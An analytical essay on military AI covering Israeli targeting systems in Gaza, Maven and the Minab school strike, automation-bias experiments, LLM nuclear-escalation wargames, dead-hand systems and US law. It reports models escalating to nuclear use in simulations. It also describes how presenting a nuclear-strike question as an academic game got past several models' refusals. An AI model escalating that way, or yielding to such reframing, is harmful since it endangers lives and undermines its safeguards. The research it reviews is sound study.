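The most detailed allegations about short reviews concern Lavender, a program that Israel's army used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They come from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call that relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Four of them said it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

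About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged that it was right about the link to Hamas in 90% of cases, and the army then let officers act on its output without looking at the underlying intelligence. One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., described spending about 20 seconds on each name to confirm that the target was a man, and having "zero added value as a human". The army still estimated civilian harm after this check, but two of the officers said that it allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

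The sample of 300 names was probably large enough, since the margin of error on a 90% result is only about three and a half percentage points. But B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold, and that looser definitions brought in police and civil defence workers. A 90% result at one threshold is weak evidence of accuracy for the names that a lower one adds. Even if the rate had held, 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been marked by mistake. The check that B. described could not have found most of them, because it could only catch women. B. said one common error was that a militant had given his phone to his son or brother, which the check would have missed.

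The IDF, Israel's armed forces, denied using AI "that identifies terrorist operatives" and called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Meyer (2024) noted in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* that Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite later Washington Post reporting and consider it likely that the early accounts of reviews lasting seconds were incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

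The first part of the army's denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of an Israeli military AI centre. According to +972 Magazine, which obtained footage, the officer described software that ranks people by their likeness to known militants, and said the army had used it in 2021 to find commanders of Hamas missile squads. The officer also said that people set the threshold and make the decisions. So there is good evidence that Israel had such scoring software, and weaker evidence for the 20-second reviews. The war crimes researcher Elliott (2024) argues in *Expedient or Reckless?* that much depends on whether a second round of vetting followed the machine's first look. The army's statement doesn't settle that, because it describes what the directives require, while B. was describing what officers did.

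The army has been more open about the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which proposes buildings instead of people. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its AI-assisted targeting unit produced 100 a day in 2021. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, based on accounts from seven current and former intelligence staff, uses the army's figures to compare successive wars. Israel struck 1,500 targets in 11 days in 2021, about 136 a day, and 15,000 in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, about 430 a day. By mid-December the total had passed 22,000, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

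The Israeli army says that the Gospel reduces civilian casualties, but Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools Israel used in Gaza relied on faulty data and rough estimates. Better data would not have prevented all the deaths. The target files showed how many civilians an attack would probably kill, and commanders decided how many deaths were acceptable. An analyst who confirmed every detail could therefore still have approved a strike that killed a family.

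The software increased the number of targets. Intelligence staff told +972 Magazine that the air force ran out of militarily valuable targets after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. Slow target production had limited the bombing, whether or not anyone intended it to, and the Gospel removed that limit. Someone who worked in the targeting unit said that the staff "are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate", which makes careful review hard.

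### Maven in the war on Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and Google, an early partner, withdrew the following year, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Palantir's Maven Smart System grew out of that project. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, the system combined radar signals, intercepted communications and images into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and suggested a route and munitions, as the Pentagon's chief AI officer said in a talk reported in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

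*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. The first figure averages about one target every 86 seconds, but reviewers may have had longer for each one, because many people can work at once and planners can prepare a list long before a war. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, says that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 afterwards. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the ability to cross-check is eroding as a result.

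Cross-checking matters because Maven has made many mistakes in tests. Air Force Times reports that, according to Pentagon figures published in 2024, Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The software has probably improved since, but the figures suggest that analysts could then improve considerably on its results if they had a chance to check them.

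### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. At least 123 children died, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths in all and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

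Older records showed the school's site as a military base. But publicly available information showed that the school was there, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old images with new ones, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note and the military's systems did not share data, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder.

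Press reports differ on how much AI contributed to the strike on the school. In March, Semafor's sources blamed people. By September, Bloomberg was reporting that an unreleased Pentagon review attributed the strike to old intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). That headline overstates this by naming only the AI system. EconoTimes, also citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

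These accounts can all be true. People failed to update a record, the software passed the error on, and officers relied on the software for work that used to take analysts hours. Maven's map outlines schools and other protected places in blue, but a school that is missing from the data gets no outline. Whether AI "caused" the strike depends on whether a slower process would have found the school. Analysts using the same old records might have missed it, but comparing two satellite images is routine work, and there was time to do it. The building had stood in the same place for years and Washington chose the day of the attack, whereas a warship's crew may have less than 20 seconds to stop a fast missile. An attacker has good reason to strike many targets at once, before the enemy disperses, but it can check them beforehand.

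Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which was in a contract dispute with the Pentagon over other uses of its models, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

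Outsiders cannot check either statement, and the military may have trouble doing so too. After American strikes in Iraq in early 2024, a senior official boasted that AI had helped find the targets. But Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, later said it "did not know" whether that was true, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*.

The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike by 26 November, O'Connor reports. It opened the investigation in March and delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

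### Experiments on human approval

It is unclear from both wars how often people correct a machine's mistakes, because nobody outside the armed forces can see the proposals that reviewers rejected. Experimenters can avoid this problem by deliberately giving people wrong advice.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest such experiment on a military task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In all but a ninth of the rounds, they received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst after answering and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the instructions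 described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Those who knew a little about AI followed it most readily, and those who knew nothing or a lot were more cautious. Horowitz and Kahn's model gives these chances of switching after advice from an AI:

| Measure of background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
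|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The differences are modest, and the right-hand end of the curve is based on few people, because only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points.

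A bigger limitation is that switching isn't always a mistake. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than tossing a coin, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser. So the experiment is better evidence of who relies on AI than of who relies on it too much, and it provides little evidence about trained analysts.

To help fill that gap, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age from the earlier experiment who had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could work out the right answer, the cadets followed wrong advice from an AI in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%.

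Those rates are low partly because they are shares of all the trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates rose to 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. These trials still include cases in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI. If first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds (77% for cadets and 52% for civilians), cadets who began with a right answer gave it up after wrong advice about one time in nine, and civilians about one time in three.

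The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that distrust of AI is the more common problem. That conclusion looks shaky because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. It covers 516 rounds, and the cadets completed only about 520 easier rounds with AI advice of any kind. If so, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

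The comparison on wrong advice is more convincing and supports the view that preparation helps. The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of cases when it had been tested extensively and 4.6% when it had not, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. But Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that training made the difference. The cadets knew more about AI to begin with, and the civilians had taken part three years earlier. The experiment also tested only whether people accept bad suggestions, not whether they overlook things the software fails to flag.

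A cadet who judges ten aircraft in a few minutes is in a different position from an officer who approves dozens of names a day for weeks. Experience with a reliable machine may make people careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more errors of this kind when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Similarly, B. said that the officers checked Lavender's output at first but stopped once they had seen that it was usually right.

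### What it takes for review to work

David Petraeus, a retired US Army general, said in October 2026 that a person probably made the final decision in the Minab strike. He may well be right, and that may matter a great deal for deciding who is liable, but it doesn't explain why nobody noticed the school. Requiring a person's approval cannot prevent such mistakes if that person has only the information the software has, or is under orders to accept its output.

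Supporters of these systems reasonably reply that armed forces can improve review. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations, and the West Point results suggest that some people can do this. But training is of limited use if the organisation doesn't want questions. On B.'s account, the officers who approved Lavender's names were following army policy, and a better-trained officer under the same policy would have had the same 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that when procedures tell staff to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, senior commanders are at fault, not the person at the screen.

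The time available for review depends partly on staffing. The table shows roughly how many analysts an army would need on each day if they worked eight-hour shifts and only reviewed targets.

| Targets a day | Two minutes each | Half an hour each | Two hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 430 (average for the first month in Iran) | 2 | 27 | 108 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 63 | 250 |
| 5,000 | 21 | 313 | 1,250 |

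Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If a force kept an eighth of those 2,000 as reviewers, it could spend two hours on each of 1,000 targets a day. With 20 people, it would have less than ten minutes for each, and less than two at 5,000 targets a day. An army can choose to use some of the labour the software saves to check targets.

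Extra hours help only if the reviewer has something new to look at. At Minab, that would have meant a recent satellite image or the earlier analyst's note. It would also help to display how old the information was and how often proposals with a similar score had turned out to be right. The cadets' behaviour suggests that trained people use information about reliability when they have it. However, Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or very demanding explanations may increase misplaced trust, and that the designs that work best make people verify the answer for themselves.

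Audits could show whether human review is working. Auditors could slip proposals known to be false into the queue and count how many the reviewers stop, much as airports test their staff by adding images of weapons to X-ray screens. This is a better test than the rate at which reviewers reject proposals, because a rejection rate of 2% could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking it. An army would also have to record which targets AI had proposed. Central Command apparently could not establish this in 2024.

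Some real targets will escape as a result. A missile launcher may drive away during a two-hour review and fire at a city the next morning, so shorter reviews make sense for targets that are both mobile and dangerous. That exception would not have covered the school at Minab or a junior militant asleep at home.

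## Escalation: what AI systems do in simulated crises, and who may launch

A mistake about one target can kill everyone in a building. A mistake about an enemy's intentions can start or widen a war, and between nuclear powers it could kill millions. Delegating decisions to AI could lead to that kind of mistake in three ways:

- Bad advice. A system misreads the enemy or recommends too harsh a response, and leaders follow it. A person still decides, so safety depends on whether that person can question the advice and does.
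- Authority to act. A system attacks or retaliates by itself because of a false alarm or a badly written rule. Safety depends on what commanders let it do without asking.
- Interaction. Two sides' automated systems respond to each other, and the fighting grows before anyone can step in. This can happen even if both systems work exactly as their designers intended. Neither side can test for it properly, because neither has the other's software.

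Automatic missile defences carry less risk of escalation than most weapons. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile, but shooting it down harms nobody on the other side. The risk is much greater if the system is also allowed to attack whoever launched the missile.

### From the Flash Crash to a "flash war"

The usual example of the interaction problem comes from finance. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, at its lowest. Much of the fall and most of the recovery each took only minutes.

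The two American market regulators published a joint investigation that September. They found that an investment fund had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, together worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and sold them on to one another within seconds. That raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and the price began to recover when trading resumed.

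Each program had followed its own rules. In a "flash war", a term the defence analyst Paul Scharre did much to popularise, weapons would do something similar. If each side's system answers every attack with one that is a fifth stronger, then after 20 exchanges the attacks are 1.2²⁰, or about 38, times as strong as the first. If each answer is a fifth weaker instead, they shrink to 0.8²⁰, or about 1% of the first. Whether the conflict grows therefore depends on how strongly each side responds, while speed determines how many exchanges happen before a person can intervene. Systems that respond once a minute complete 20 exchanges in 20 minutes, while governments that respond once a day need nearly three weeks and have many chances to change course.

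A military could therefore lower the risk of escalation by setting its systems to respond with less force than the enemy used. But the two sides may disagree about what counts as less.

The stock market analogy fails in several ways. The exchange had the authority to stop every trader at once, whereas a commander can stop only one side's weapons, and doing so while the enemy's weapons stay active may be dangerous. The exchanges also cancelled the most extreme trades afterwards, but deaths can't be reversed. When prices moved sharply, many trading firms' programs switched themselves off, which worsened the crash by leaving fewer buyers. By contrast, weapons that stop when something unexpected happens should usually calm a confrontation, provided the enemy doesn't exploit the pause.

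War is also slower than trading. Missiles take minutes to arrive, and ships take hours or days. Both sides also eventually run out of ammunition. The analogy to trading works best for cyberattacks, or for armed drones already facing each other at close range, and less well for a war between fleets.

There is no confirmed case of a flash war, so some of the best evidence comes from a game. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020), a report from the American research institute RAND, describes how people played governments in an imagined future confrontation in East Asia, where both sides had many autonomous systems. To signal resolve, players changed how much autonomy their systems had, and the speed of those systems led to escalation that nobody had intended. The report also warns that machines may be worse than people at noticing when an enemy is trying to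 calm things down.

The players' use of the settings is the most worrying result. Switching weapons to automatic gives up some control, which makes a threat more believable but also makes an accident more likely. This was a single game with imaginary weapons, so it makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how often it would occur.

### Language models in charge of countries

Most experiments since then have used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Two early experiments framed the debate, though the models they tested are now obsolete.

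In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of the same model play eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. They tested five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a raw version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each model played ten times starting from a calm world, ten from an invasion and ten from a cyberattack. The countries could choose from 27 actions, including talks, trade deals and nuclear strikes. All five models sometimes escalated, in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs included nuclear attacks. The raw GPT-4 was the most erratic, and wrote of its nuclear arsenal, "We have it! Let's use it." But GPT-3.5, which had been through the safety training, also escalated sharply.

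*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people, which Rivera and colleagues had not done. It presented the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national-security experts, playing in teams, and to models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Nuclear weapons were not an option. The models and the experts agreed considerably on the general direction of their responses. They differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive, depending on the model and the instructions. The models were also poor at imitating different kinds of people, as describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they did.

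In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models and a much longer game. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced its intended action, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it announced. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them described in words, without numbers. Occasionally the game simulated an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more extreme one, and only that model knew about the accident.

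The table shows how far each model escalated in its 14 appearances, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. "Tactical" weapons are used against forces on the battlefield, while "strategic" strikes target the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of a strategic nuclear threat | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
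| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 (deliberate) |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 (both after accidents) |

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use. Payne's scale ranks a threat of strategic attack above the use of a tactical weapon, so the count may include games in which a side made that threat without using a nuclear weapon. In one game, Claude said it preferred such a threat because it stayed "below actual nuclear use".

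GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most between settings. In open-ended games, it lost all four matches against other models and reached the tactical level in only one of six appearances. Against itself, it played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. With a deadline, it won six of eight matches and reached the tactical level every time. If its six wins had fallen at random among those 12 matches, it would have lost all four open-ended ones only about 3% of the time. But the deadline games also had different storylines, so Payne can't be certain that the deadlines caused the change.

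Even then, GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. In one case it chose a final nuclear warning, and in the other a set of nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The game's accident rule turned both into all-out war, and an enemy would have seen only that result.

The models were also bad at anticipating changes in an opponent's behavior. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was far ahead and thought GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening because it had not carried out an earlier threat. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won. Gemini made a similar mistake twice, once after writing that the opponent's empty threats might hide a real attack. Whether it advises or makes the decisions, a system that has learned an enemy's habits in quiet months may be confidently wrong when the enemy becomes desperate, although human intelligence services have made the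 same mistake.

In about 650 choices, the models never picked any of the eight options for giving ground or surrendering. The mildest action they took was a return to the starting line, which they chose 45 times. Opponents de-escalated after only about a quarter of nuclear moves.

### What the games can show

Nobody dies in these games, and the instructions can push a model towards a particular answer. Payne's briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so Gemini may partly have been playing that role when it talked of using an unpredictable reputation as "a tool". Claude justified pressing its advantage by citing the scenario's statement that "this opportunity may not come again". The results are therefore weak evidence of what a model would do when given a neutral prompt, but they can still help in judging AI advisers, since an officer in a real crisis could easily write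 a similar prompt.

The August 2026 paper *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* shows how much the presentation of a scenario can matter. In its scenario, two invented countries compete for a resource, and only one has nuclear weapons, so it can destroy the other without fear of retaliation. The researchers wrote nine rounds of rising tension in advance, asked nine models to choose the tenth move, and varied only the language of the prompt. The paper's full title recommends asking in Japanese. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. Experiments of this kind therefore remove one safeguard, the model's refusal, before measurement begins, and a military might or might not remove it too.

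*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) makes the related point that wargames in general may involve less moral judgment the more abstract they are. A model that picks "level 10" from a list of pressure levels has less to weigh than one that reads about a city.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which models changed their decisions when a crisis prompt was reworded or just run again. Payne's pairs of models met in six different scenarios, which gives variety but doesn't show whether a second run of the same scenario would have ended the same way. The benchmark addresses this by repeating runs and shuffling the order of the possible answers. It also puts real countries in the decision-maker's role, which is useful because earlier tests found that models' advice depended on which state was acting. The models generally favoured Western countries and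 disfavoured Russia, a bias that could make their advice especially poor in a crisis with Moscow.

Payne's game also had no human players, so it is hard to say whether the models were unusually reckless. Payne compares them with history, in which no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But people are bolder in games than in office. Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that involved senior officials, ended in a major nuclear exchange, according to the political scientist Paul Bracken. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with people. Payne summarizes their study as showing that the models were "significantly more aggressive", but leaves out how far the models and people agreed.

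There is evidence that users can restrain the models. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) added two simple, non-technical interventions to an earlier wargame design and substantially reduced escalation throughout the game. It concludes that calls to keep language models out of national-security work are premature. The result is encouraging, but it also confirms how easily instructions change these systems' behavior, and another user's instructions may make them escalate more.

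Newer models have replaced all three models Payne tested, and Sonnet and Flash were not their makers' most powerful lines even at the time, so the exact percentages are of little use for predicting what today's systems would do. GPT-5.2's change of behaviour is likely to stay relevant for longer. A tester who had seen only its open-ended games would have called it cautious, perhaps too cautious. A military that wants to use a model as an adviser should therefore test it with deadlines, losing positions and differently worded briefings before relying on it. Payne writes that "no one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions". That is nearly true of language models, but people have proposed handing such decisions to other automated systems, and the Soviet Union came close to building one.

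### Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the warning centre south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He correctly reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently registered as rocket flames.

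Petrov later explained that he did not expect the Americans to start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he distrusted a system that was still new, and that the ground radars showed nothing. He also admitted that he had not been sure. He had no power to launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for the radars whatever he said, so it may be an exaggeration to say he saved the world. But relations were very tense, because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and a wrong report would have reached leaders who were inclined to believe it.

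Petrov's best argument could easily be programmed as a rule that treats a report of only a few missiles as doubtful. That rule would have worked in 1983, but it would have failed on 9 November 1979, when computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian air-defence command, displayed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Officers checked with the satellites and radars directly and found that they had detected no missiles. In both cases people had information besides the alarm to consult, which the officers who approved the strike on the school at Minab seem to have lacked. Software can make such comparisons too, but only if its designers have thought of the right ones.

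False alarms are an even bigger problem for nuclear warning systems than they were for Patriot over Iraq, because real nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1% a year, which is high, and a warning system raises only one false alarm every ten years. Over 1,000 years there would be about ten real attacks and 100 false alarms, so ten of every 11 alarms would be false. An automatic response to such warnings would probably start a nuclear war long before a real attack occurred.

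### Perimeter and the case for a "dead hand"

A system that waits for nuclear explosions avoids most of those false alarms. Perimeter, which the Soviet Union put into service in 1985, was based on this idea. A Russian commander said in 2011 that it was still in use. The journalist David Hoffman described Perimeter in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing on interviews with people who had worked on the system.

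Soviet leaders would switch Perimeter on in a crisis. Its sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions, such as light, radiation and shaking of the ground. If they detected these signs and contact with the military command had been lost, the authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. These officers could fire rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. The designers had also considered a fully automatic version, but the Soviet leadership apparently rejected it. Perimeter therefore left the launch decision to people, though they would have had almost no information and very little time.

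Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, argued that it made nuclear war less likely. A leader who fears dying before giving the order has a strong reason to launch as soon as a warning arrives. With Perimeter switched on, the leader could wait to see whether the warning was true, because retaliation would follow even if the leader was killed. This is a good argument that Perimeter encouraged caution, but it can't justify the system as a deterrent, because the Soviet government kept it secret from the enemies it would have had to deter.

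In 2019 two American specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States build an automated system of its own, in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, an article for the website War on the Rocks. They argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles may leave a president too little time to learn of an attack, decide on a response and send the order. An enemy that noticed this might hope to destroy the American leadership first and escape retaliation. To remove that hope, they suggested an AI-based system that would detect an attack and order a response the president had chosen in advance. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) which suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control.

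The weak point in Lowther and McGiffin's argument is the assumption that retaliation has to be fast. The United States keeps submarines with nuclear missiles at sea, where a surprise attack is very unlikely to find them all. If some survive, the country can retaliate an hour or a day later, and needs only someone with the authority to give the order. Governments can provide for that without a computer. American presidents have a line of successors and airborne command posts, and every British prime minister writes letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed. Lowther and McGiffin could reply that an attack might also cut communications with the submarines, but an automated system would need those communications too, so this is a reason to improve them.

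The proposed dead hand would deter attacks because nobody could stop it from retaliating, but this would also make a false alarm catastrophic. If designers added a way for people to stop it, the threat would be somewhat less credible, and the system would again depend on a living person with enough time to decide. Nobody could test the system against real examples either, because no country able to respond with nuclear weapons has ever suffered a nuclear attack. Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre and generally wanted more AI in the armed forces, said in the same year that nuclear command was the one area where he would hold back.

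### What American law would forbid

American law discourages automated nuclear launch but does not clearly ban it. In the defence act for fiscal 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, Congress declared that the use of AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a statement of policy with no penalty or procedure. In the same section, Congress wrote favourably of using AI for early-warning networks and planning.

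The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June 2026 with a draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill that would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", Arms Control Today reported. Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. In its own summary of the bill, the committee mentions the ban only as one of several "prohibited uses" within a broader law on how the Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons.

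Small differences in wording could matter. The committee largely followed the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. That bill covers only the launch of a weapon, not its detonation, and allows exceptions "as may be provided in another statute". Under both texts, if a president switched on a dead hand, a system that would retaliate under certain conditions, a government lawyer could claim that the president had made the decision and the machine had merely carried it out. The more natural reading is that whatever judges the conditions to be met also initiates the launch, but the drafters could have said so explicitly.

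A larger gap is that the clause does not cover advice. An AI system could still report an attack, estimate the enemy's intentions or recommend a nuclear response. A president could have ten minutes to decide and only one confident AI recommendation to go on, and the decision would still comply with the clause. The clause would not have applied to the Soviet false alarm, because the computer raised the alarm and a person judged it. The committee's text also leaves out the ban on AI choosing targets for nuclear weapons that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

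Going further and banning all AI from nuclear command could leave a president with less accurate information. Early warning has depended on computers for decades, and better software might catch the kind of error that Petrov faced. A narrower rule might work better, such as one requiring that two independent kinds of sensor agree and that the president be shown how often similar alarms have been false.

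The clause had not become law by early December 2026. As of mid-October, the full House of Representatives had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The House committee's version was vaguer, directing the Pentagon to update its own directive and leaving it more discretion. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which appears to be the compromise between the two chambers, is dated 8 December. The two versions were so far apart that the nuclear clause may not have survived the negotiations. Without it, the rule that a person must decide on a nuclear launch would rest mainly on policy and on statements such as those that American and Chinese leaders have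 made, which a later president could abandon without asking Congress.

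## The argument that adversaries will do it anyway

Someone can accept that autonomous weapons make mistakes and may speed up a war, and still want to build them because the enemy will. Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second most senior official, raised the problem in 2016. He said that the United States might face a competitor more willing to give authority to machines, and would then have to decide how to compete. The argument runs as follows:

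1. Rivals will delegate military decisions to machines.
2. Delegation will give them a decisive advantage over forces that wait for people.
3. Restraint on our side would not change what they do.
4. So we must delegate too.

If delegation brings no great advantage, a rival that delegates is making a mistake that others don't need to copy. If rivals would respond to restraint, holding back might be safer. The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that delegating would do less harm than falling behind.

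### "Speed wins"

Hegseth gave the official version of this argument on 9 January 2026, in an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. He wrote that military AI will be "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". He told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't fully do what people intend. He did not estimate either risk.

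The strategy requires suppliers to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release. It lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers", and it creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09, which sets out the senior review for autonomous weapons, is department policy rather than statute, so the board could apparently waive parts of that review too.

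Trump made a similar case in June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He wrote, without offering evidence, that competitors were using AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", and promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage". But he also required military AI to be reliable and controllable, and kept commanders accountable for its use. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz, the former official who led the 2023 update of the Directive, finds more continuity than change. The text supports Horowitz, since it keeps most of the safeguards. The January strategy, however, covers what officials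 should do when a safeguard causes delay.

In these documents, "speed" mostly means how quickly the armed forces adopt new software. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model*, from an American foreign-policy institute, also describes the race as a contest over how quickly a promising tool gets from an experiment to the troops. A force could update its models every month and still have an officer approve every strike. One of Hegseth's seven lead projects, Agent Network, would use AI agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", which could include firing. Even for this project, he did not order anyone to remove people from the decision.

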